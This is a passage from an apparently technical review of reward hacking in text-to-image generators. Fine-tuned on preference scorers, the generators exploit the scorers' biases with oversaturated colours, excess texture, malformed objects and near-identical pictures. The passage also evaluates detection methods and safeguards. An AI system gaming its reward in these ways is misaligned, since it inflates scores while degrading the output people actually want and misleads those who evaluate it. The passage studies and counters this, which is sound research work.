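| Pinterest's policy gradients | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Training on the original generator's pictures, weighted by score | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| Repeated training on the generator's own best pictures | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest score on the reward it was trained on, but raters ranked it fourth. Its pictures were crowded with detail and covered in high-frequency noise, a fine grain that changes from pixel to pixel. LAION's predictor, which none of the methods optimized, scored ReFL above the untuned model, so it would not have revealed the problem. It also gave its second-highest score to the method that raters liked least. Raters ranked only tuned generators, though, so their ranking does not establish that ReFL's pictures were worse than the untuned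 model's. Stopping ReFL's training earlier might have produced better pictures.

### One generator, several rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the same generator on one reward at a time, which makes it possible to attribute the differences to the reward. They used Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of small pieces, much as a language model writes text, and trained it for about 3,000 steps in each run. The rewards were:

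- HPSv2, for human preference
- Grounding DINO, a program that detects the objects named in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together

They tracked these scores throughout, along with LAION's predictor, PickScore, the image-quality scorer DeQA, and two scorers based on vision-language models, VQAScore and UnifiedReward.

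Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and LAION's score but lowered both measures of prompt alignment, Grounding DINO and ORM. The pictures had vivid backgrounds and striking, oversaturated colours. The measurements collapsed shortly after step 1,200. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised those scores, lowered HPSv2, LAION's score and DeQA, and produced plain scenes with an object in the middle. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

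The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colours stayed unnatural because much of the improvement still came from HPSv2. Every run, including this one, also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. Adding the two scores together can't discourage these errors if neither score falls when they occur.

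To test this directly, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had visible artifacts. A reliable scorer should score the clean picture higher.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
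| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 did about as well as guessing. LAION's predictor did worse, by a margin that chance would produce only about one time in 50. Grounding DINO and ORM seldom scored the flawed picture higher, but they usually gave both pictures the same score, so training on them provides little pressure to fix a bent racket.

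### The artifact reward

The last row of the table is the team's own remedy. ArtifactReward is an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, with a carefully worded question. Its score is the share of probability that the model gives to the answer "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

A program improved the question using about 200 labelled pictures, while the model's weights stayed fixed. In each round, the model answered the current question for every picture. The program then selected some of the wrong answers, generated a critique of the question and rewrote it. It kept the versions for which the model gave the correct answers the highest probability. The first question was only about artifacts that look unrealistic. A later version mentioned irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors,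 and included an instruction to ignore deliberate styles and surreal elements. Since the model receives only the picture, it has to guess whether a distortion was deliberate.

ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, counting ties as half. Much of its lead comes from having almost no ties. UnifiedReward was right on 78% of the 110 pairs where it gave the two images different scores. Hong and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so some of these pairs may have been used to improve the question, and the 80% could be a little high.

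They then added ArtifactReward to each training run. The table gives Hong and colleagues' results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. GPT-4o judged the images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge, such as what people eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival.

| Training reward | Match with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
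| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPSv2 as the only reward made the images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward made them much more realistic than the untuned model's images, but removed most of the aesthetic gain, partly because the colours became less intense. It also did not fully restore faithfulness to the prompt.

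Training the smaller, 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on HPSv2 alone improved all three of GPT-4o's scores, with realism rising from 0.355 to 0.452. The same reward lowered two of the three scores for the larger model. The small model's pictures were poor to begin with, so training on even a flawed reward may have corrected many real faults. All these benchmarks used models as judges, and the team reports no human comparison of the trained generators.

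### The FLUX.1-dev result

A frequently repeated example concerns FLUX.1-dev. Promptfoo's *Reward Hacking Via Adversarial Imitation*, an entry in a catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, states that training the generator on HPSv3 alone raised its score to 12.94 while its result on UniGen, a test of prompt following, dropped to 66.86. The entry summarizes work by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, whose results are different:

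| Training | HPSv3 | UniGen | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 51.84 | 3.297 |
| Imitating 13,000 pictures from a stronger generator | 9.28 | 58.22 | 3.306 |
| HPSv3, using its gradient | 12.21 | 58.50 | 3.425 |
| HPSv3, using policy gradients | 12.56 | 61.27 | 3.450 |
| FAIL, using gradients | 10.82 | 62.17 | 3.394 |
| FAIL and HPSv3, using gradients | 12.94 | 60.88 | 3.483 |

FAIL trains the generator against a second network that learns to tell the generator's pictures from those of the stronger generator. The score of 12.94 comes from combining FAIL with HPSv3, which the team presents as a remedy. HPSv3 alone reached 12.21, and 66.86 is not among the paper's results.

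Whether other measures "fell" also depends on the comparison. The UniGen score after training on HPSv3 (58.50) is lower than after training with FAIL (62.17) but higher than the untuned generator's (51.84). Most of the gain over the untuned generator may come from an earlier stage of training, because FAIL starts from a version already trained to imitate 13,000 pictures, and the HPSv3 runs apparently do too. If so, training on HPSv3's gradient raised the HPSv3 score by 2.9 points and the UniGen score by only 0.3, which is closer to the milder form of reward hacking, in which quality stays the same.

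The example pictures look worse after training on HPSv3 alone, and Ma, Li and colleagues describe oversaturated colours and unnatural fine texture. Yet the score from UnifiedReward, which the run did not optimize, rose. The policy-gradient run reached a higher HPSv3 score than the run that used the scorer's gradient, and it followed prompts better. This is some evidence that using a scorer's gradient does more harm for the same score, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

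The untuned generator was also at a disadvantage because the team switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard setting that strengthens the prompt's influence at each denoising step. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), switching guidance off lowered the untuned FLUX.2-klein's HPSv3 score from 9.07 to 0.65. Tuning the generator only to write text correctly raised the score without guidance to 6.70, a large apparent gain in visual appeal that still left it below the untuned generator with its usual guidance.

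Another run in the *FAIL* paper is a much clearer case of over-optimization. The team trained a reward model to score the stronger generator's pictures above FLUX.1-dev's own, then tuned FLUX.1-dev on it. After 50 steps, HPSv3 was 10.18 and UnifiedReward was 3.341. After 400 steps, the training reward had risen further, but HPSv3 had dropped to 8.90 and UnifiedReward to 3.256, below the untuned generator. The team's explanation is that 13,000 examples were too few for a reliable reward model.

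### Recurring failures

**Colour.** Oversaturation is the most common complaint about HPSv2 and also occurs with HPSv3. Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, used DanceGRPO to train a generator on ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3 in turn, and found that HPSv3 gave the most natural colours and the least reward hacking. This is consistent with the FLUX.1-dev result if HPSv3 is harder to exploit but still exploitable. The two experiments also used different training methods. Both teams judged colour by eye. The closest available measurement is the drop in realism from 0.547 to 0.475 in the larger Janus-Pro, but that drop also reflects malformed objects. Average saturation would be easy to calculate and would separate the colour change from the malformed objects.

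**Excess detail.** In *GARDO* (2025), training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO added unnecessary and sometimes unwanted details, and the images got worse as training continued. This is a little surprising, since HPSv2 can penalize content that the prompt doesn't mention. Perhaps fine texture raises the score without changing the subject of the image. The Pinterest experiment best measures the loss of quality, with ReFL ranking first on ImageReward and fourth with raters.

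**Near-identical pictures.** *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) describes how DDPO, trained on LAION's predictor, can end up making similar high-scoring images. Clark and colleagues had the same problem when they trained DRaFT on that predictor, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A simple way to measure it is to generate $n$ pictures for one prompt and average the distance $d$ between all pairs:

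$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

If $D$ falls while the score rises, the generator is producing fewer kinds of picture. *Reward Score Matching* plots $D$ against the score, using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity, for the distance.

A generator can vary its compositions and still lose variety in what it depicts. At Pinterest, training a generator on ImageReward made the skin tones in its images less evenly distributed. A measure of imbalance rose from 0.567 to 0.659, where 0 is perfectly even and 0.866 means everyone has the same skin tone.

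*Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which HPSv3 favoured an image that ignored the prompt. The prompt asked for a black-and-white image, but HPSv3 gave a colour picture 10.953 and a black-and-white one 9.276. By the plain Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means that 84% of people would choose the colour picture. Training only the sampling settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX was enough to make the models neglect the prompt. For most settings, the tuned version won more comparisons when judged by HPSv3 than when judged by Google's Gemini.

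Training on a reward for prompt alignment can lower image quality. One such reward, GenEval, uses an object detector to check whether a picture contains the requested objects. Late in training on GenEval, *Reward Score Matching* found a slight drop in PickScore, probably because simple, unambiguous pictures are easiest for the detector. *GDRO* (2026) found a much larger decline in quality when Flow-GRPO trained FLUX.1 on GenEval and on another task. The versions with the highest rewards tended to lose the most in UnifiedReward's ratings of coherence and style.

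### How researchers detect it

The cheapest check is a held-out reward. Suppose the optimized score $r$ and the held-out score $h$ both contain the quality people care about, $q$, plus some errors:

$$r=q+b+e,\qquad h=q+b+e'$$

Here $b$ is the error that both scorers share, while $e$ and $e'$ are the errors specific to each scorer. If training exploits only $e$ and the pictures get worse, $r$ rises and $h$ falls, so the check works. But if both scorers overrate bright colours, making the colours brighter might raise $b$ by 1 point and lower $q$ by 0.4 points. Both scores would then rise by 0.6, and the check would appear to confirm an improvement even though the pictures had become worse.

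These scorers are likely to share errors. LAION's predictor, PickScore and HPSv2 all use CLIP, so they can't detect any flaw that its embedding leaves out. HPSv3 doesn't use CLIP, but its training data overlaps with that of PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, so it may share some of their errors. At Pinterest, some of the methods used ordinary training pictures that had all scored at least 6 on LAION's predictor, so its scores are a poor measure of those methods.

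A different architecture and different data may not be enough either. In Hong and colleagues' runs on the larger Janus-Pro, training on Grounding DINO also raised ORM, although Grounding DINO is an object detector and ORM is a vision-language model. Both give high scores to pictures with easily recognizable objects. *GDRO* deals with a similar problem by correcting the reward with UnifiedReward's ratings. It leaves out the alignment rating for GenEval because that rating rises as the reward hacking gets worse.

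A drop in a held-out score doesn't prove that the images got worse. Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 lowered GPT-4o's aesthetic rating of the images from 0.653 to 0.582 but made them more realistic, so whether the change is a loss depends on what the user wanted.

Human comparisons avoid the scorers' shared errors, but a rater who sees one picture from each generator can't tell that the tuned one makes nearly the same picture every time. Diversity measures detect this repetition, but they also count random faults as variety, so a generator whose pictures were all bad in different ways would score well.

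Comparing generators at the same score is also fairer, because a method that has trained for longer will usually have degraded the images more. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) compares methods at a PickScore of about 23.45, with three training runs each. It also reports diversity and FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from a reference set. DRaFT-LV raised the optimized reward a great deal but did worse than the other methods on the remaining measures. The held-out scores include HPSv2 and CLIPScore, which are both built on CLIP, as PickScore is, so FID and diversity are probably the more independent evidence.

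## Training experiments that try to prevent reward hacking

Developers can limit reward hacking by restricting the generator or by changing the score. If a scorer overrates bright colours and the developer only restricts the generator, brighter pictures still score higher, so a longer training run or a looser restriction can bring them back. If the developer corrects the scorer's error instead, more training should not make the pictures brighter.

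### Keeping the generator close to the original

The KL penalty is the usual restriction, and it treats quality and error alike. Write the score as $r=q+b$, where $q$ is the quality people care about and $b$ is the scorer's error. In the ideal tuned generator, a picture's odds change by the factor

$$e^{r/\beta}=e^{q/\beta}\cdot e^{b/\beta}$$

A larger $\beta$ weakens the effects of real quality and scorer error equally, so a picture that the scorer overrates by 1 point gains exactly as much as one that is 1 point better. The penalty can still help, because a scorer's largest errors are probably on strange pictures, which the original generator rarely makes.

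Deng and colleagues tested a KL penalty in 2024, using LAION's aesthetic predictor as the reward. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the names of 45 common animals as prompts, over 250 rounds of 512 scored pictures each. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, ended up making similar pictures for every animal. Their own method, PRDP, has the penalty, but with a penalty weight of $\beta=0.1$ it failed in the same way and reached even higher scores. With $\beta=10$, the pictures still matched their prompts and scored well above the untuned generator's. The comparison between the two values of $\beta$ is better evidence of the penalty's effect than the comparison with DDPO, because DDPO differs from PRDP in other ways too.

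The $\beta$ of 10 in the published code corresponds to at most 0.2 in the formula, because the code averages the log-probabilities over the 50 denoising steps, while the formula adds them up. If $\beta$ were 10 in the formula, an extra point would raise a picture's odds by only 11%, too little to explain the improvement. Because of this difference between the code and the formula, other developers can't simply copy the number.

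Deng and colleagues checked the results with HPSv2 and PickScore, not with human raters. Both scorers, like LAION's predictor, use CLIP. CLIP recognizes animals well, so these scores are a reasonable check on whether the pictures show the right animal, but they are much weaker evidence that the pictures don't look artificial.

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a stronger penalty. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained to write text correctly, and versions were compared when each first reached a text-recognition score of 0.96, so that none could look closer to the original model just because it had learned less. Raising the penalty strength $\beta$ from 2 to 5 cut the distance from the original model's images, measured by FID, from 219 to 137. Diversity rose from 0.128 to 0.192, compared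 with 0.258 before tuning. Training took twice as long, and with $\beta=6$ at least one of the three runs failed to reach the target.

The penalty reduced the damage at the same score, so it did more than slow training. However, the generator could reach the target without making strange pictures, because correct spelling doesn't require them. If a scorer prefers oversaturated colours, some of the damage itself raises the score, and a penalty can prevent that part only by lowering the score.

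### Stopping early

Early stopping works in a similar way, because a generator usually changes less with fewer updates, and it also saves computation. In the FLUX.1-dev run described in the previous section, which used a reward model trained on 13,000 examples, held-out scores were higher after 50 steps than after 400.

Damage from reward hacking is hard to notice in time. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* automates the detection: every 100 training steps, GPT-4o compares sample images with examples of early damage. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test cases, and the checks added about 0.4% to the cost of training.

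The paper's run began with CLIP, HPS, and two newer scorers, ICT and HP. At step 200, GPT-4o detected the oversaturation and vertical stripes typical of training on HPS, so the program dropped HPS and went back to the model saved at step 100. At step 600, GPT-4o detected the blurred detail typical of CLIP, so the program dropped CLIP and went back to step 500. A single stopping point would not have suited both scorers, because the HPS flaws appeared much earlier than the CLIP ones.

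According to the paper, early stopping does not remove the causes of reward hacking. This is correct, because resuming training on the same score will soon cause the same damage.

### Keeping the starting noise ordinary

In noise optimization, the generator stays fixed, so the safeguards have to act on the noise. Optimizing the noise for higher scores can introduce a pattern into it, which the generator then turns into an unrealistic picture.

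The starting noise of FLUX consists of 65,536 numbers, which should look like independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. ReNO controls only their overall size. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, use a stricter penalty:

$$L=L_1+L_2+25\,L_{\text{power}}$$

$L_1$ penalizes noise whose average differs from 0, and $L_2$ penalizes noise whose average square differs from 1. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 would avoid both penalties, so the third term uses the spectrum, which measures how strongly the noise varies at each frequency. In ordinary noise, all frequencies have about the same strength on average. The program averages the strength over groups of 16 frequencies before comparing it with the expected value, so that single frequencies can still vary as they do in ordinary noise.

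It's unclear why the method removed a checkerboard in a demonstration. The program shuffles the numbers before it calculates the spectrum, and a shuffled checkerboard looks just like random noise, so the penalty's value can't be used to detect the pattern. Perhaps the method changes each number a little differently in every round, which would gradually break up the pattern. This would also fit the paper's warning that a low penalty doesn't guarantee ordinary noise.

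In their main experiment, Hwang and colleagues optimized LAION's score for images that a one-step version of FLUX generated from animal prompts, and used HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out scores. Without a safeguard, LAION's score rose while both held-out scores fell steadily, and the images developed cartoon-like artifacts. With the new penalty, all three scores were higher than with ReNO's penalty or an earlier one based on covariance. The search took about ten minutes for 500 rounds on a workstation graphics card, and a user has to repeat it for every image.

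This safeguard keeps the search closer to pictures that the generator might ordinarily make. It doesn't change LAION's predictor, so the search still moves toward whichever of those pictures the predictor overrates. Because no people judged the results, it is unclear how much of that bias remains visible.

### Cancelling a scorer's bias

Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO), by Shen and colleagues, changes the score itself. It scores the same picture twice, with a different phrase in front of the prompt each time, and subtracts one result from the other. For a scorer built like CLIP, this gives

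$$r_{\text{SRP}}(x)=f(x)\cdot(C_1-C_2)$$

where $f(x)$ is the picture's embedding, $C_1$ is the embedding of the prompt with a wanted quality, such as "Realistic photo", and $C_2$ is the embedding of the prompt with an unwanted one, such as "CG Render".

Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. Suppose a red tint adds 0.3 to the score whether the prompt includes "Realistic photo" or "CG Render", while natural skin texture adds 0.5 with the first phrase and 0.1 with the second. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0.4 for the texture and nothing for the tint, so the generator gains no score by making pictures redder.

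The subtraction also cancels much of the reward for following the prompt, because the prompt is the same in both texts. One alternative in the paper weights them unequally:

$$r=f(x)\cdot\big((1-k)\,C_2+k\,C_1\big)$$

The two weights add up to 1, so the combined score keeps both the reward for following the prompt and the full bonus for a red tint. A larger $k$ only makes the tint matter less in comparison. The main version of SRPO applies the positive score while the network removes noise and the negative score while it adds noise, at different noise levels, so the cancellation isn't exact there either.

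SRPO includes a second technique, Direct-Align, which lets training cover the early denoising steps. It adds known noise to a finished picture, has the network remove a small part of it and subtracts the rest exactly. This gives a usable picture even when the noise is strong. In a test with PickScore, annotators marked the most pictures as too smooth, too saturated or lacking detail when training covered only the last quarter of the noise levels. This supports the team's view that late steps are especially prone to reward hacking.

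The main experiment tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. Ten trained annotators and three experts took part in the evaluation, which covered 500 prompts with five annotators per prompt. The last three columns give the percentage of ratings that were "excellent", the highest of four grades.

| Training | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
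| None | 0.289 | 1.115 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 1.178 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align alone | 0.294 | 1.223 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 29.4 |

SRPO raised the overall share of excellent ratings more than fivefold while leaving HPSv2.1 unchanged, whereas every method that raised HPSv2.1 lowered that share. Choosing methods by ImageReward, a held-out score, would have favored the wrong ones, since it rose most for Direct-Align used on its own and barely changed for SRPO. The Direct-Align result also suggests that SRPO's improvement came from the contrast between the two texts rather than from training on early steps. SRPO training took only ten minutes on 32 GPUs.

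The team that developed SRPO also evaluated it, and the annotators graded realism and detail, which the training had targeted. Someone who wants a flat cartoon may not prefer SRPO's images. Still, this is some of the strongest evidence for any safeguard in this section, because people judged the images and the differences are very large.

The method depends on how well the scorer has learned the chosen phrase. "Painting" is the most frequent such word in HPSv2's training prompts and gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" is rarer, and training with it produced grid-like artifacts. Subtraction removes errors that both texts share, but it keeps errors tied to one phrase, such as an association between "realistic" and dull colours.

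LAION's predictor and similar ones don't take text as input, so there are no phrases to contrast. For these, Shen and colleagues add a little noise to the picture and subtract the noisy picture's score from the clean one's. They report less reward hacking with a newer predictor, Aesthetic Predictor 2.5, but their evidence is a set of example pictures. Slight noise leaves a colour cast intact, so the cast's effect on the two scores should largely cancel. It also leaves composition intact, so the subtraction may remove the reward for good composition too. The noise does destroy fine texture, so an undeserved bonus for texture could remain.

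*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) corrects the score in another way, without retraining the scorer. It takes gradients from a flattened version, in which small changes to the picture have less effect on the score. This should help with a faint texture that raises the score only in one exact form. A general liking for saturated colours is already stable under small changes, so flattening probably leaves it in place. (A later section covers a correction for facial attractiveness.)

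### Balancing several scorers

Adding a second scorer helps if it penalizes what the first one overrates, as the artifact reward in the previous section did for malformed objects. Shen and colleagues object that the result is often just a compromise. CLIPScore tends to reward underexposed pictures and HPSv2.1 oversaturated ones, and a weighted sum still has both biases.

The paper on Pareto-guided optimal transport sees a deeper problem. Some prompts allow much higher scores than others, yet the usual loss has the same target $C$ for all of them:

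$$L(x)=C-\sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

For some prompts, training pushes pictures beyond the score that a good picture can get, because the loss keeps falling for as long as the scores rise, however high they already are. The paper attributes this to $C$ being out of reach for those prompts, but that explanation can't be quite right. $C$ is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and training with $C=10$ is identical to training with $C=1{,}000$.

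Before training, the paper's method generates 50 pictures for each prompt and keeps those on the Pareto front. A picture is on the front if no other picture scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. For example, if three pictures score (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 1) on two scorers, the first two form the front, and the third is dropped because the second beats it on both.

During training, the program takes new pictures that score below the front and matches them to points on it:

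$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_{\gamma}\sum_{m,j}\lVert R(y_m)-R(x_j)\rVert^2\,\gamma_{mj}$$

Here $x_j$ are the new pictures, $y_m$ the pictures on the front, and $\gamma_{mj}$ is how much of $x_j$ the program assigns to $y_m$. Optimal transport finds the assignment with the lowest total cost, and training then reduces the remaining distances. Once a picture's scores reach the front, this part of the method stops pushing them higher, so it works like early stopping for each prompt separately.

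The second phase has no such ceiling, because its targets are the best of the generator's current pictures, which can keep improving. This phase drops HPS and CLIP and continues with ICT and HP. The paper justifies this choice by the scorers' accuracy in predicting human choices, which was 88% for ICT and HP, 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. But ICT and HP come from earlier work by the same lead author, as does one of the two test sets, so the comparison may favour them.

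With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo as the generator, 48% of the pictures scored higher than the untuned generator's on both ICT and HP, compared with 36% after training on HP alone. Only 17% improved on all four scores, compared with 14% after training on HP alone. Preparing the fronts took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step took 3% longer.

Ten annotators also compared pictures for prompts from DiffusionDB. They preferred the new method to the untuned generator in 76% of cases, to a weighted sum of the four scores in 80%, and to training on HP alone in 61%. The paper mentions 300 prompts, but all of its published win rates are exact fractions of 93, so each may rest on only 93 judgments. In that case, the lead over HP alone is uncertain. Choosing a better scorer may explain much of the improvement, and the method does nothing to correct the errors of the scorers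 that remain. The paper itself lists overly smooth transitions as the typical damage from ICT, and edge artifacts and oversaturation as the damage from HP. (Combinations of preference scores with written rubrics appear in a later section.)

### Scoring groups of pictures

A scorer that rates one picture at a time gives every copy of the same attractive picture the full score. A group reward compares a whole set of pictures with a reference set, usually by the Fréchet distance:

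$$\mathrm{FD}=\lVert\mu_p-\mu_q\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_p+\Sigma_q-2\big(\Sigma_q^{1/2}\Sigma_p\Sigma_q^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

$\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ are the average features of the generated and reference pictures, and $\Sigma_p$ and $\Sigma_q$ describe how much the features vary. If all the generated pictures are the same, $\Sigma_p$ is zero and the second term becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_q)$, the full variation of the reference set. FID is this distance calculated from the features of one particular image-recognition network.

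FID normally requires about 50,000 pictures, far too many for each training step. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, start with 5,000 generated pictures, replace 50 of them with new ones and recalculate the distance. The 50 new pictures share the result as their reward:

$$R(g')=-\mathrm{FID}\big[(\mathcal G\setminus g)\cup g',\ \overline{\mathcal G}\big]$$

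$\mathcal G$ is the generated set, $g$ the pictures removed from it, $g'$ the pictures added, and $\overline{\mathcal G}$ a set of real photographs. Training took about 20 hours on 16 graphics processors and lowered the FID of SiT, which generates images from class labels such as "goldfish", from 8.30 to 5.77. The distance computed with a different network's features also improved, from 230 to 165, so the gain isn't limited to the features used in training.

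Training SiT on ImageReward instead of FID raised FID to 34.26, reduced variety and added rainbow patterns. The run trained on FID was expected to do better on that measure. Li and colleagues did not combine the two rewards or report human ratings. They also found that the gains from this kind of training nearly vanished with the usual sampler, which adds no fresh noise. A second method avoids this problem by using the reward only to choose how to average eight saved versions of a model. It lowered the FID of EDM2-XS, a small generator, from 3.74 to 3.52.

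None of this involves taste. A group reward based on photographs teaches a generator to resemble those photographs, whether or not people like them.

Passaro and colleagues use a group reward as an addition to another score. Their simplest version needs only the distance $d$ between pictures:

$$r_{\text{group}}(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[d(x,x')\big]-\mathbb E_{y\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

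The first term rewards a picture for differing from the generator's other pictures, and the second penalizes it for differing from the original generator's pictures.

This could help with the earlier example, in which 60% of raters prefer style A and training with $\beta=0.1$ makes it 98% of the output. If two pictures have a distance of 0 when they share a style and 1 when they don't, and the group reward has a weight of 0.4, style A settles at about 82% of the output instead. Pictures in style B get a larger bonus as they become rarer, which partly offsets the scorer's preference for style A.

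The measured gains are smaller. On GenEval, ordinary training with the best KL penalty reduced diversity from 0.302 to 0.174 by the time the score reached 0.96. The group rewards raised diversity to between 0.193 and 0.225, recovering 15% to 40% of the loss, but each step took 3% to 9% longer. Passaro and colleagues did not test an aesthetic score. They point out that staying close to the original generator preserves its biases.

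### Rewards during denoising

Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAST*, add a reward at every denoising step, where DDPO has only the finished picture's score. The extra reward is the squared distance between the current picture $x_t$ and the starting noise $x_T$:

$$R_{\text{int}}=\lVert x_t-x_T\rVert^2$$

Its weight falls as the picture becomes cleaner, while the weight of a KL penalty rises. The program also ends denoising early when a picture seems finished, after 31 steps on average instead of 50. (This shortens the making of each picture and is different from stopping training early.)

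With these changes, DDPO reached an average of 6 on LAION's predictor in 2.2 hours instead of 6.7. The evidence for faster training is much better than the evidence that the method remedies reward hacking, which is partly how Yan and colleagues present it. Their comparison at an equal LAION score of 6.5 gives little support for that claim. With all 50 steps, PickScore was 21.84 with the method and 21.72 without it, and ImageReward was 1.01 and 1.00. People and ChatGPT did rate the method's pictures above those of the alternatives. However, the distance from the starting noise is unrelated to a scorer's mistakes, so there is no clear reason why rewarding it would correct them.

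### Which safeguards change the error

| Safeguard | What happens to the scorer's error | Evidence apart from other preference scorers |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | It stays, but the generator moves less | Diversity and FID, for spelling and object tasks |
| Early stopping | It stays, with less time to exploit it | GPT-4o's inspections, checked against experts |
| Ordinary starting noise | It stays, but the search covers fewer strange pictures | Example pictures only |
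| SRPO | The part common to both texts largely cancels | Human ratings |
| Pareto-guided transport | Scorers that fail visibly drop out; the others keep their errors | Human comparisons |
| Group rewards | It stays, but repetition costs something | Diversity and FID, without an aesthetic score |
| PAST | It stays | Human and ChatGPT ratings |

Developers could combine these methods. SRPO changes the score, so it could run alongside a KL penalty or a group reward, which would limit the errors that SRPO doesn't cancel. Shen and colleagues found that plain subtraction worked almost as well as their more complicated version. Plain subtraction needs only two scores per picture, so it should also work with DDPO and Flow-GRPO, although they did not test this.

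## Controlled changes to colour, lightness and style

Generators tuned on HPSv2 often produce oversaturated colours, but their compositions, details and faces change at the same time. The training runs therefore don't establish which change raised the score. In a controlled edit, the experimenter takes one picture, changes one property, leaves the rest alone and scores both versions:

$$\Delta_i(d)=s\big(x_i^{(d)}\big)-s\big(x_i^{(0)}\big)$$

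Here $s$ is the scorer, $x_i^{(0)}$ is the original picture and $x_i^{(d)}$ is the same picture after an edit of size $d$. Most of what the subject and composition contribute to the score cancels out. Averaging $\Delta$ over many pictures at each of several edit sizes gives a curve. If the curve rises steadily, the scorer rewards more of the property. If it peaks in the middle, too much and too little of the property both lower the score. Judging whether the score should change in this way requires human ratings of the edited pictures.

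### Lighter and darker skin

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) tested LAION's predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 in this way. (Mingyang Xu of Peking University is not the Xu who led the work on ImageReward.) It used 210 photographs from FairFace, a public collection of faces, and 54 pictures that Stable Diffusion XL made from prompts naming six skin tones. A program shifted the lightness of the skin by −15 to +15, in steps of 5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and blended the edges. The three scorers that need a prompt always received "a photo".

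Xu reduces each curve to two numbers. The fidelity index is the drop in score when the skin gets lighter or darker, so it is positive if the original does best. The asymmetry is negative if darker versions score higher than lighter ones. Xu also simulates best-of-n selection by keeping the highest-scoring of four versions of a picture. The last two columns give the change in skin tone compared with a random choice, in degrees on a dermatological scale where higher is lighter. An asterisk marks results not statistically distinguishable from zero.

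| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Best of four, synthetic | Best of four, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's predictor | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2°* |
| PickScore | −0.051* | −0.008* | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014* | +0.016* | −0.2°* | −1.3°* |

On the synthetic faces, LAION's predictor gave higher scores to darker skin, and selection by score darkened the result by about one of the six skin tones. On the real faces, its scores formed an inverted U with the unaltered photograph near the top, and a very slight advantage for lighter skin remained. PickScore's scores also formed an inverted U on the real faces. The pattern was too weak to be certain for ImageReward and absent for HPSv2.

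Xu compared the synthetic and real results on three measures for each of the four scorers. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons reversed sign with both results statistically significant, and three of those were for HPSv2. PickScore's significant effects became smaller on real faces but did not reverse.

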